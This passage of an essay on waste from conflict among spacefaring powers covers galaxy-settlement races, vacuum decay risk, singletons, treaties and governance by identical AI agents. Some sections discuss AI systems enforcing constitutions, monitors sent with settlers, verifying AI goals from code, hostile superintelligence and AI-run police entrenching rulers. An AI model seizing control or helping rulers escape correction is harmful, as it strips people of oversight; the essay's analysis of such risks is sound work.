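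But neighbours can watch and copy each other. Sandberg finds that if two groups with the same technology and full information start together, the richer one wins, because it can send the same ships to the same places slightly faster. The poorer group might surprise it by putting all its energy into a few fast ships for the best targets. Once both reach the speed limit set by dust and radiation, extra energy for speed gives neither an advantage.

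That limit also restricts what a locust could gain by burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A ship already moving at 0.99c can never go much more than 1% faster, and launching a 500-tonne ship at 0.999c takes only about 2 milliseconds of the Sun's output. A locust would therefore need a reason other than speed to burn a galaxy.

### More ships instead of faster ones

In the 2026 exchange, Greenblatt objected to Dai that launching probes at nearly full speed takes so few resources that burning more wouldn't help, though he said he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be totally wrong. Dai replied with an argument, written by a language model, that racers would have to turn almost all the matter and energy around them into propulsion. Another participant objected that this argument lacked numbers, and that extra speed gives no meaningful advantage beyond a certain number of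 nines in the fraction of light speed (0.999...).

Dai conceded the point about speed, but argued that a power could probably still gain by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them. Sandberg had noted the same possibility in 2018. When rivals have reached the speed limit, each extra probe gives a power another chance to arrive first or to survive when a rival's probe fails.

The argument about the number of probes is stronger than the one about speed. If all probes are identical and equally likely to arrive first, a power's chance of getting a galaxy equals its share of the probes. This is the contest formula with m = 1, as in Dai's two-galaxy game. The formula would overstate the waste if probes that arrived close together could divide the galaxy instead of leaving all of it to the first.

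However, the powers can burn only the resources they acquire early enough to use in the race. At the first launch they own parts of one solar system, so burning all of it would waste one star out of at least 10²¹. The waste becomes serious only if they also spend the resources of the galaxies they settle on the race.

The participant who had objected to the argument about speed thought that settlers in most of those galaxies would be too late to compete. By the time settlers in the middle had slowed down and begun to harvest large amounts of energy, the frontier would be far away. Dai answered that the objection assumes either that ships can fly directly across the universe or that harvesting a star takes millions or billions of years. If ships can't compete beyond about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and settlers can quickly turn matter into energy (for example, with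 small black holes), colonies behind the first wave would keep finding new targets within range.

Late starters can catch up if the frontier moves below the speed limit. A colony that spends 1,000 years harvesting its star and then launches at 0.999c overtakes a frontier moving at 0.99c after 110,000 light years. If the frontier moves at 0.999c and the colony at 0.9999c, the colony overtakes it after 1.1 million light years. If both move at the limit, late starters never catch up and can only compete for galaxies that the first wave missed or failed to settle.

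Racing might also lead powers to use resources too early. Sandberg warns that this could lose a factor of 10³⁰ compared with waiting for a colder universe, although Bennett and colleagues dispute the benefit of waiting. Sandberg therefore thinks a free-for-all could be harmful, even though speed itself takes few resources. He favours setting ground rules before the settlers lose contact.

The size of the loss depends mostly on how fast settlers can turn a galaxy into ships. If each galaxy puts all its starlight into the race for five million years, long enough for ships to reach neighbours nearly five million light years away, it uses 0.05% of the starlight it produces over ten billion years. If settlers could convert most of the galaxy's matter in the same time, and extra ships kept winning territory, they might use up a quarter of all resources, as Dai's game predicts, or more with more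 than two rivals.

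## Weapons that destroy without winning anything

A power that could defend its galaxies against invaders for billions of years might still lose them to an attacker willing to destroy them rather than capture them. This problem came up in the comments on Carlsmith's talk, where Greenblatt had put the chance that space favours defence at about 80%. One reader found it contradictory to believe that and also take *vacuum decay* seriously, a hypothetical process in which a bubble of altered physics spreads at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.

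Greenblatt replied that "defence dominant" meant only that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with little effort against others who want them. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so Greenblatt treated it as a separate question. Based on reports from the best-informed people, Greenblatt thought there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause it.

The deterrence sum V/g doesn't cover a vacuum bubble either, because defences can't stop one and whoever starts it isn't trying to gain V. If Greenblatt's 40% were right and somebody were certain to use the weapon early, the expected loss would be 40%, twice the loss Greenblatt expected from unchecked locusts.

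### Stone's case against settling the stars

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) argues that spreading out eventually makes a civilization less safe. Settlements on other planets protect against asteroids and nuclear wars, whose damage stays local, but not against a catastrophe that spreads from star to star. Stone thinks that some such catastrophes are probably possible, that a galactic civilization would contain many independent actors able to start one, and that even a tiny chance of each doing so would add up to near certainty. When asked, Stone said that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%.

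The argument extends an older one about a single planet. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* describes Bostrom's 2019 idea that some level of technology almost certainly destroys any civilization that doesn't take extraordinary precautions. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* had also argued, from evolutionary biology and international relations, that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely.

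### Adding up small chances

Suppose each of N actors has a chance q of starting such a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them does so in T years is (1 − q)^(NT), and when q is small this is very nearly

e^(−NqT).

The table assumes 100 billion star systems, each with its own government, over ten billion years. The last column also assumes that the civilization uses its resources at a steady rate and that the first catastrophe ends everything at once.

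| Chance per system per year | Expected number of catastrophes | Chance of none | Average share of resources used in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²³ | 0.01 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻²² | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10⁻²¹ | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 10⁻¹⁹ | 100 | practically zero | 1% |

These are extreme standards. At 10⁻²¹ a year, a single system would go about 70 billion times the present age of the universe before causing a catastrophe, yet the galaxy would still more likely than not suffer one.

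Ord replied to Stone with a model that compares this danger with the benefit of having backup planets. Each planet's civilization has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every civilization. Survivors resettle the lost planets unless every planet fails in the same century.

| Number of planets | Chance per century of losing everything |
|---|---|
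| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

Ord chose the values arbitrarily, and with different values the safest number of planets wouldn't be six. But for a wide range of values, the risk falls and then rises as planets are added, because a few backups are enough to deal with local disasters and each further planet only adds another possible source of a disaster that affects them all.

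### What physics allows

In physics, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares our vacuum to a boulder in a valley, with a deeper valley on the other side of a hill. If the deeper valley exists, our vacuum is only *metastable*, meaning it can last for an enormously long time but has a small chance of quantum tunnelling through the hill.

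Vacuum decay would begin in a tiny bubble, which the online essay *Destroying the universe* compares to the bubbles in a fizzy drink. A very small bubble shrinks away because making its surface takes more energy than its interior releases. Past a certain size, the interior releases more energy than the surface takes, and the bubble grows. A vacuum bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light, so its victims would have almost no warning. Chemistry as we know it would be impossible inside, and a 1980 calculation by Coleman and De Luccia suggested that the interior would collapse, leaving no chance for some other kind of life.

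According to calculations, spontaneous decay is extremely unlikely even over cosmic timescales. Today's particle accelerators are not a danger either. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth throughout its history without triggering decay, some in collisions about 50 times as energetic as those in the largest collider.

It is much less clear whether a far more advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay on purpose. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 105 researchers for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* and received 20 answers. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable. High estimates came from those who trusted the standard theory of particle physics, which predicts metastability, and low ones from those who suspected that unknown physics makes the vacuum stable. Six people chose 50%, often to say that nobody can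 know.

The respondents then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven answered 0%. Several argued that the hot early universe, or some natural event in the 13.7 billion years since, would already have triggered it. Five answered 90% or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything the laws of physics permit. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, although the individual answers they describe imply an average of at least 25%. The average matters less than the split between these two groups of experts, who are nearly certain of opposite answers.

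Both arguments have weaknesses. *Destroying the universe* points out that we have no direct evidence that the early universe was hot enough to settle the question, and that natural collisions reveal little about what a civilization could arrange deliberately. One of Stone's readers objected to the opposite argument by noting that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

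*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that our vacuum is metastable at around 90%, and the chance that an advanced civilization could trigger its decay at around 25%. Multiplying the survey's two averages gives roughly 10%. Stone uses 50%, but one reader thought Stone had confused the possibility of decay with the ability to cause it. All of these figures are too high to ignore, but they rest only on informed judgement about physics that nobody can test yet.

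Vacuum decay matters so much here because the other candidates are weaker. Stone lists ten candidates and guesses how likely each is to be possible and to end a galactic civilization. If the guesses are independent, they imply a 99.6% chance that at least one is possible and would end such a civilization. But most of that comes from self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence and aliens, which a prepared power might well fight off. Leaving out those three and the collapse of society, which needn't spread, lowers the figure to 71%. Stone admits that 1% would be a more cautious guess than 10% for the most speculative physics, such as time travel. Making that change, including for strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact), and giving vacuum decay a 25% chance lowers the figure to 28%, nearly all of it from vacuum decay. However, Stone expects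 the list to contain less than half of the real dangers.

### Independent actors and constant chances

The formula treats each actor's chance as separate from everyone else's, but they all live under the same physics. If there is a 75% chance that no such weapon can exist, the chance of survival is

0.75 + 0.25 × e^(−NqT),

which never falls below 75%, no matter how many actors there are or how long they last. Small chances add up to near certainty only in the universes where the weapon works.

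The actors may not decide independently either. A critic of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that humanity would almost certainly build a superintelligence before an interstellar civilization, and that it would control the physical world wherever settlers went, so nobody could carry out a dangerous experiment. Another reader expected people to enforce laws in distant colonies by sending AI monitors with the settlers.

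Stone answered that the dangerous moment is the launch of the first ship able to start a chain of settlements, which might come before superintelligence. Later, faster ships could probably catch up with it, but the settlers might refuse to be ruled by an AI system. Stone seems right about the danger of an early launch but concedes a lot, because if civilization can still bring the first colonies under common rules, N is the number of governments rather than the number of stars. Ord similarly doubts that doubling a star system's population would double its risk, since a well-governed system is safer than its most reckless citizen.

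Shared software would also reduce the number of independent decisions. If every star system runs a copy of the same carefully tested AI system, the chance that any of a billion copies goes wrong may be no higher than the chance that a single copy does. All the copies could fail together, but that is no worse than a single failure if one is enough to cause the catastrophe.

The last premise is that q, the yearly chance per system, stays the same for billions of years. Ord notes that a civilization can survive indefinitely if it keeps cutting its risk by a constant fraction each century. If q halved every thousand years, the total risk over all future time would equal that of 1,440 years at the original rate, about seven million times less than the risk from ten billion years at that rate. For a 90% chance of survival, 100 billion systems could then each start with a q of 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead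 of 10⁻²².

Better physics could cause a fall like this in the risk of accidents, because people would know which experiments to avoid. It would do less to prevent deliberate use, and might even make it more likely, because everyone would know how to do it.

### How far the damage spreads

Even a bubble growing at the speed of light can't cross the cosmic event horizon, so later bubbles would destroy less. A bubble that started 12 billion years from now could reach only half as far on a map of today's galaxies as one that started today, so it could reach only an eighth as many galaxies. Once galaxy groups are isolated from one another, a bubble would destroy only one group.

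The danger from other groups is therefore limited. If the number of actors in each region stays constant, the total chance that a bubble ever reaches us from outside equals the chance over about 5.8 billion years at today's rate. This limit offers little reassurance if most of the reachable stars are inhabited, because N is then at least 10²¹. The danger from within a group has no such limit.

Settlers might also outrun the bubbles. An appendix to *Destroying the universe* models a civilization whose galaxies sometimes trigger decay after settlement. If the frontier moves fast enough, the bubbles behind it never catch up, and some galaxies near the edge survive. Otherwise the bubbles overtake the frontier and, if they are common, almost nothing survives. In that model, ships moving at 0.99c stay ahead only if at least about 170 million years pass between each galaxy's settlement and any decay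 it triggers. At 0.999c, the minimum is about 17 million years. Even if the frontier stays ahead, most of the settled galaxies are lost if many bubbles form.

### Who would do it

An attacker who gains nothing from war needs a different motive from most of those discussed so far. Millidge imagines a power that hates another's ideology enough to bombard it indefinitely. If both have dispersed, neither can destroy the other, and the siege might last for as long as the attacker is willing to spend a small but noticeable share of its energy on it. An attacker that could trigger vacuum decay wouldn't need a siege to destroy its enemy, but it would usually have to accept its own destruction.

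Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying the galaxy is compassion. Someone who believed it contained astronomical suffering, and saw no other way to end that suffering, might consider its destruction an improvement. The threat of retaliation would not deter such a person. Preventing extreme suffering would therefore also make everyone else safer.

A blackmailer near enough to collect a ransom might want the weapon only for its threat value, as in Dai's game with the button.

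One reader in the exchange with Greenblatt suggested a selfish use for such weapons that requires no threat. A power that wants to use its resources quickly could destroy the interior of its own territory while living in the outer shell. Patient rivals would then have less reason to fight over the shell, since it would soon vanish. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible in principle. The plan seems unlikely, but with enough powers, one might have such values.

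Even a civilization with ordinary values could cause a catastrophe by accident. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* considers experiments at extreme energies a concern for every civilization in the universe, whoever carries them out. Ord had long favoured a common constitution to stop settlements from attacking one another, but realised from Stone's post that even peaceful, well-meaning settlements would multiply the risk of accidents.

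### What guarding against it takes

A power that fears vacuum decay has to stop everyone within reach from starting it, because there is no defence afterwards. Guarding its own borders, as it could against invasion, isn't enough. Neither is watching from a distance, since a bubble arrives almost as soon as the news of it. The guards would have to live beside the people they watched and be able to act without orders from home, and monitoring everyone this way amounts to a form of government.

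The earlier figures suggest how much it might be worth. With a 25% chance that the weapon can exist, the expected loss without any monitoring is a quarter of the loss in the table:

| Expected number of catastrophes if the weapon exists | Expected loss of resources |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 22% |

Monitoring that stopped 99 out of 100 attempts would turn the last case into the first. It would be worthwhile if it took less than about 21% of all resources, but a waste if the number was already 0.1 without it. Nobody knows q to within a factor of a billion, so a cautious civilization might spend a lot of resources on monitoring it didn't need.

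Sensors and guards might use only a small part of that, but restrictions on settlements could take more. Ord suggests limiting settlements to uninhabited energy collectors, simple technology, or virtual worlds whose inhabitants can't affect anything outside. The virtual worlds might lose almost nothing for someone who cares mainly about happy lives, but the loss could be large for someone who values exploration or independence. Only the part of these losses that hostile actors make necessary counts as conflict waste, because a peaceful civilization would still have to prevent accidents.

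No monitoring system could cover aliens its builders had never met. Stone suggests that a civilization with good safeguards should perhaps spread as fast as possible, so that no independent civilization could arise in the places it reached first. That would bring back the race for unclaimed galaxies, with safety as the motive.

The longer a civilization waits to use its resources, the more likely a catastrophe is to happen first. If the expected number of catastrophes is 10 over ten billion years, a civilization that used everything in the first ten million years would face only a 1% chance of one in that time. But it would give up whatever it could have gained by waiting for a colder universe, even if nobody ever triggered a catastrophe.

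## Single authorities and treaties as remedies

A civilization that feared vacuum decay would need guards in every settled system, working under common rules. The same rules could limit arms buildups and end the race for unclaimed galaxies, both of which continue mainly because no power can rely on the others to stop. In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government fall into a war of all against all, and that they escape it by giving one authority a monopoly on force. Scholars disagree about whether any authority could hold such a monopoly across star systems, and whether its subjects would be better off.

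### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't qualify if independent colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

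The term "singleton" covers much more than world government. A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. It could also exist without a ruler, since Bostrom would count all advanced cultures together as one agency if they came to hold the same basic values. A singleton could contain many independent groups with different goals, and a machine might only keep the peace in the background.

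The least familiar form is a shared code of conduct whose followers would favour one another, giving outsiders a reason to join. Suppose that obeying the code uses up 2 units of a power's resources a year, and that the benefit to each follower rises in proportion to the share of powers that follow it, up to 10 units if all do. Once more than 20% of powers follow the code, others gain by joining, and it spreads to all of them. Below 20%, followers do better by leaving. If the full benefit is only 1 unit, joining is never worthwhile. This may be the case for distant galaxies, which could exchange little except information.

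According to Bostrom, these forms can all solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. A singleton could end arms races and prevent the kind of settlement race that Hanson modelled. It could also change which traits competition rewards, so that locust-like values no longer had an advantage.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence about a civilization spread across light years, because it happened entirely on one planet.

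### Five routes to a common order

Powers could reach a common order in several ways, which differ in what maintains the order and how much waste they remove.

| Route | What enforces it | Waste it removes | Waste that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The victor's monopoly on arms | Arms races and settlement races | The war, and policing the defeated |
| Voluntary federation | Shared courts and forces, and the benefits of membership | Arms races and settlement races between members | Guarding against outsiders and breakaway members |
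| Merged aims | An AI system that controls both sides' weapons | Arms, and the refusal to pool resources | Searching for secret reserves |
| Division before settlement | Launch inspections, then each owner's defences | The race for unclaimed galaxies | Each owner's permanent defences |
| Commitments built into every probe | The probes' own software | Arms and races between the probes | Guarding against probes without the commitment |

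Conquest wastes the fewest resources if it happens early, when the powers own only parts of one solar system, but that is also when a war is most likely to kill everyone. The winner would get the whole endowment, even if they had poor plans for it.

Rival AI systems might instead merge their aims by building a successor with a goal that both accept. They would have to choose the goal carefully. Suppose A and B want to fill galaxies with different things, and agree that A's wishes deserve 60% of the weight. If x is A's share of the galaxies, the obvious goal is to maximise

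0.6x + 0.4(1 − x).

But this is highest when A gets everything, because each galaxy counts for more when A has it. Maximising x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is A's share, gives A exactly 60%. The successor might also find a use for galaxies that A and B each value at 80% of their favourite use. If it used every galaxy that way, both would do better than with shares of 60% and 40%. It could even put all the galaxies' matter into one black hole, which wary rivals would never do. The difficulty is the usual commitment problem, since each side has to hand over its weapons before the successor can protect it.

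In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes a treaty that would let each side keep its own aims. Two countries would make all their military and police AI systems loyal to the treaty, and each would verify that the other had done so. This would require much better methods for identifying an AI system's goals from its internal code. MacAskill thinks such treaties are possible in principle, and that some would appeal to both sides because they would avoid the losses from war.

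Dividing the galaxies before anyone leaves would need the least government later, but some at the start. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can hold it, every power gains by secretly sending probes to galaxies assigned to others. Inspectors could watch for this while everyone still launches from one solar system, but they might have to do so for a very long time because faster probes could overtake earlier ones. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe at 0.9999c would overtake one at 0.999c on the way to a galaxy a billion light years away, even if it left 900,000 years later. The inspectors could stop sooner if the first probes travelled as fast as dust allows.

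Commitments built into probes might not need inspectors after launch. Forethought describes a way to make a constitution last. The founders would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give that system control of the police and armed forces, and store copies in many places. As later versions learn and change, the system would reload the original to check their interpretation of the constitution. A probe could carry the whole system. But the probes could disarm only if everyone's probes carried it, so somebody would still have to control the launches.

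### Why strong defence makes enforcement harder

Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers a cap on how much any power may own, enforced by the only actor large enough to crush a violator. Powers might evade the cap by combining their resources, so the enforcer would have to oversee communications and draw borders, which Stone finds hard to reconcile with free will. Neighbours could instead join forces against anyone who broke the rule, but among billions of civilizations, some would probably decide the rule was pointless. A third possibility is to equip every civilization's infrastructure with sensors that would sound an alarm but have no power of their own.

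The offence-defence ratio, g, limits all such schemes. If ten star systems rebel together and put their entire output into defence, the enforcer needs the output of 10,000 stars to subdue them when g is 1,000, but only 100 when g is 10. Perhaps 15,000 stars lie within 100 light years of the Sun, so at the higher ratio an enforcer using only nearby forces would have to own about two thirds of them.

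But a high g also lets independent powers protect themselves with very little spending, so a single authority is hardest to maintain where armed peace requires the least spending. Commitments that every power adopts before it builds its defences avoid this problem, because nobody has to overcome those defences.

### How the first division could become permanent

Strong defence could also settle who owns the stars without any agreement. Forethought argues that if defenders have a large enough advantage, the first owners of star systems could hold them indefinitely. Later trade and gifts would change who owns which systems, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one.

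A finders-keepers rule would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Suppose one country has 60% of the world's wealth at the time of the auction but would have only 30% a generation later. It would get roughly 60% of the stars, and its later decline would do little to change that. A more principled procedure might avoid this, but it could also go wrong if the principle was mistaken.

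A lasting advantage for defence would end conquest, which has been a major source of political change throughout history. That would save the resources powers now expect to lose in wars. But if one owner filled its galaxies with suffering, nobody could rescue the victims by force.

### The case against a cosmic Leviathan

Phil Torres, who argued in Nautilus that settling space could raise the risk of human extinction, thinks no authority could keep the peace there. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a commentary on Torres's academic paper, reconstructs the argument: peace between colonies requires some kind of interstellar Leviathan, and because settlers can't build one, they can't rule out a catastrophic war.

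Torres gives three reasons why settlers would fail. Isolated colonies would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species with different emotions and ways of understanding the world. Distance would prevent them from sharing institutions and would cause dangerous misunderstandings. And the colonies' weapons might be so destructive, and the colonies so alien to one another, that deterrence would break down. On Earth, democracies seldom fight each other and trade gives countries a reason to stay at peace, even without a world government, but distant colonies might not be democratic or have anything to trade. Torres therefore wants to put off settlement, arguing that "the longer the delay, the better".

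In *Dark Skies*, Deudney (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about the Solar System alone, and expects settlement to produce "an interstate anarchy highly prone to total war". Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* reports that Deudney considers space "extremely offense dominant". *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (Fenwick, 2022) explains that Deudney thinks geography would prevent a unified government, and that its deep gravity well would make Earth an easy target. Fear of the colonies could then lead Earth to accept a totalitarian world government.

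Deudney's remedy is for humanity to stay on Earth for at least a few centuries. Fenwick objects that Deudney's book says too little about the coercion this would require. Someone would have to stop every country and company from leaving, so the ban would also require a single authority, though it would govern only one planet.

### Replies and political limits

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He calculates that a weapon able to scatter the Milky Way's stars would need 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than the energy from converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns, and would take tens of millions of years to work. But an attacker could wreck a galaxy's fixed infrastructure without scattering its stars, using less than a hundred-millionth as much energy by the earlier estimate for beams.

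Ćirković also argues that plunder would rarely pay, because defenders could destroy whatever the raiders had come for, and billions of unclaimed stars would be easier to take. This is a good argument while unclaimed stars remain. He adds that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that no longer evolve biologically should mostly leave it behind. But Fearon's commitment problems could lead even powers without aggressive instincts to fight if they can't trust one another's promises. Ćirković accepts that differing goals could still cause conflict, but thinks the pessimists have to show that they would.

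The reply's strongest argument is that new kinds of minds could appear on Earth as easily as in space, and on Earth their enemies would be much closer. If such diversity leads to war, a Leviathan would have to suppress that diversity on Earth first. Ćirković finds this repugnant, blames history's worst atrocities on forced uniformity, and suspects that every realistic singleton might be repugnant for the same reason. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* adds that colonies which share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and neighbours 200 light years apart may not care what the other is doing.

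Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, answers Deudney by proposing a federation. The United States grew from 13 states to 50 by admitting new members to a union that guaranteed each a republican government. Colonies on Mars could join the same way from their founding, run their own local affairs, and never become foreign threats to Earth. Crawford acknowledges that the American union suffered a catastrophic civil war and that its democratic institutions have recently come under strain.

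Deudney measures distance by how long a message takes to arrive. Crawford replies that, by this measure, the Solar System is much smaller than the early United States. A message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, but one from Earth takes at most 20 minutes or so to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto.

The comparison also limits how far the argument applies. A federation that can tolerate a message delay of three weeks each way can extend to about 3,600 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, but Alpha Centauri is more than 70 times farther. Ćirković compares delays of years or decades to those of ancient empires, and thinks long-lived people could cope with them. But such an empire leaves most decisions to its governors, and across a galaxy it could hardly give orders at all.

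Politics may prevent a common authority well before distance does. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, draws three lessons from how states have treated shared territory on Earth: some or all of the major spacefaring states will oppose any new body with authority over them, they won't all accept compulsory sharing of resources, and new space treaties won't attract enough of them to matter. The United States, for example, has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, which put an international authority in charge of mining the deep seabed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 had 17 parties in 2023, none of which could launch its own spacecraft.

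The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had 115 parties, including every spacefaring state, but it would be a poor basis for dividing the stars. It forbids states to claim territory in space, so they would need to amend or replace it before allocating galaxies among themselves. It also lets states keep ownership of whatever they launch or build there. A country might therefore own every collector around a star without owning the star, which in practice comes close to giving the star to whoever reaches it first. The treaty provides for inspections by visiting representatives, which would be unworkable between stars.

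Haqq-Misra presents the three lessons as a working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong. A treaty among a few AI systems that can verify one another's code might succeed where treaties among nearly 200 governments have failed. But any proposal needs a believable path from present politics, and crews light years from home will need to make some decisions themselves. The arguments on both sides of this dispute suggest that a federation of the Solar System would be physically easy but politically hard. The only workable authority between galaxies would be one that the settlers took with them.

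### Governing without communicating

Identical AI agents might provide that kind of authority. Agents with the same program and facts reach the same decisions, so each can predict the others' actions without asking them. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* suggests sending the same AI systems to every star, so that they would all behave in roughly the same way.

Copying errors probably wouldn't ruin the plan. Suppose each agent's program has 10¹⁵ bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Each station keeps 21 copies, and once a year it corrects every bit to match the majority. A correction is wrong only if at least 11 copies of the same bit flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶¹. With a station at each of 10²¹ stars for ten billion years, the chance of even one wrong correction is about one in 280 trillion.

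This assumes that errors strike each copy independently. A saboteur could change all 21 at once, and error correction would preserve any flaw in the original program because every copy would share it. Error correction also protects only the stored program, but an agent that governs for billions of years has to learn. Two agents that start out identical will have different experiences and may interpret the same law differently. The stored original can check them, but it might not understand what they have learnt.

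The agents would also have different information. Two stations a million light years apart might see the same two rebellions in opposite orders, so a rule such as "punish whoever rebelled first" could set them against each other. Rules that depend only on local events avoid this problem. Each agent could limit the weapons in its own system, stop unauthorised launches and forbid dangerous experiments without hearing from anyone. But it could not negotiate with newly discovered aliens on behalf of the whole civilization, or agree to change the law.

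Stone suggests that a central location could send out updates about new dangers or better moral theories, but warns that it would be a single point of failure. Anyone who captured the centre, or learnt to forge its messages, might corrupt the agents at every star in turn. The updates would also reach the farthest galaxies billions of years late, if they arrived at all. Identical agents could therefore enforce a fixed set of simple rules, but probably could not do much else.

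### Policing, tyranny and permanent mistakes

Even simple rules need enforcement, and guard labour on Earth suggests that a singleton could end arms races and still spend heavily on keeping order. Bostrom acknowledges that some singletons would also lose efficiency through extra layers of bureaucracy.

An authority could design its subjects to be obedient, which would reduce policing to almost nothing and make the society look excellent by the measure of conflict waste. Forethought expects that people in a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because the dictator would have chosen their preferences.

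A singleton that goes bad also lacks the usual corrections. Bostrom notes that if one country among many adopts a ruinous economic system, competitors may overtake it, others may invade, and its people can leave or copy better examples abroad. None of this can happen under a singleton, because there are no outside countries. Forethought adds that the people most likely to become dictators are sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic more often than other people, and that nobody could make them listen to opposing arguments.

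Temporary control could become permanent. MacAskill imagines rulers who secure their position for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 steps, they would have been in power for more than a billion years. If each step had a 99% chance of success, they would have a 76% chance of getting that far, but at 90% per step the chance would be 6%. The idea therefore depends on rulers becoming very secure very early, which AI-run police and armies might make possible.

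Carlsmith worries that some of this control over ruthless competitors may be necessary, because locusts have no interest in a deal to save resources. To protect itself from them, a society has to prevent anyone from creating them or keep them from growing strong. That could mean limits on reproduction, settlement, economic growth and new technology. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

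Carlsmith observes that people who favour such limits tend to picture the best version and get a worse one. The limits might produce stagnation or totalitarianism, and locust-like behaviour could still evolve inside the system meant to prevent it. A civilization that had restrained itself could also lose to aliens that had not, though Carlsmith's guess is that no aliens are within reach. A locust world might not be worthless either, since locusts would need great intelligence to compete, and perhaps any mind of that kind is conscious. Carlsmith still thinks unrestrained competition could be bad enough that nobody should simply allow it.

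The narrowest controls seem the easiest to defend, because a rule against building locusts, enforced by local sensors, leaves people freer than an authority that manages the whole economy. But enforcing even a narrow rule requires someone who can inspect every mind and factory, and who could use that access for other purposes.

### A small certain loss or a small chance of disaster

A simple calculation shows how reliable a singleton has to be. Let a perfectly used endowment be worth 1. Suppose that a divided world makes an error of 1%, either because its powers spend that much on guarding against one another or because one of a hundred equal powers ruins its own share. Its value is then 0.99. A singleton avoids this error, but has a probability p of turning out very bad, with a value of v. Its expected value is

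(1 − p) × 1 + p × v,

which is greater than 0.99 only if p is less than 0.01/(1 − v). The table gives this limit for several cases. The largest loss, 29%, is the earlier pessimistic figure for a power that could safely keep its black-hole plants.

| Loss in the divided world | Limit on p if a bad singleton is worth nothing | Limit if it is as bad as the best future is good | Limit if it is ten times as bad |
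|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 29% | 29% | 14.5% | 2.6% |

If a divided world loses only 1%, its inhabitants should be more than 99.9% sure that a singleton won't torture people on a vast scale before they accept it. Policing makes the requirement stricter. If the singleton uses 0.5% of all resources to keep order, the limits in the top row fall by about half, and if it uses 1%, it is never worth having.

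These limits are too generous to a divided world because they assume that none of its powers is very bad. Suppose each of its hundred powers has the same chance p as the singleton of becoming equally bad. On average, the divided world then loses about as much to bad rulers as the singleton does, and the 1% saving makes the singleton slightly better. The comparison therefore depends on how much *more* likely a singleton is to go bad than an ordinary power. If a bad ruler is ten times as bad as the best future is good, an extra chance of about 0.09 percentage points cancels the saving.

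Nobody has a good estimate of that difference. A singleton might be safer than most independent powers if its founders took great care. But there is reason to expect the opposite, given the kind of people who win struggles for total control and the lack of any outside pressure on them. Dividing the universe among copies of one AI system wouldn't reduce the risk either, because a flaw in the original would ruin every share.

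The calculation also assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. On the levelling-off curve used earlier, losing 1% of the endowment reduces value by only about five parts in a million. Avoiding that loss would justify a singleton only if its chance of wasting everything was below about one in 210,000. If half of a hundred independent powers wasted their shares, the rest would still achieve more than 99% of the possible value. People who value resources this way have little reason to want a single ruler, unless the powers that went wrong would do active harm or could destroy everyone else.
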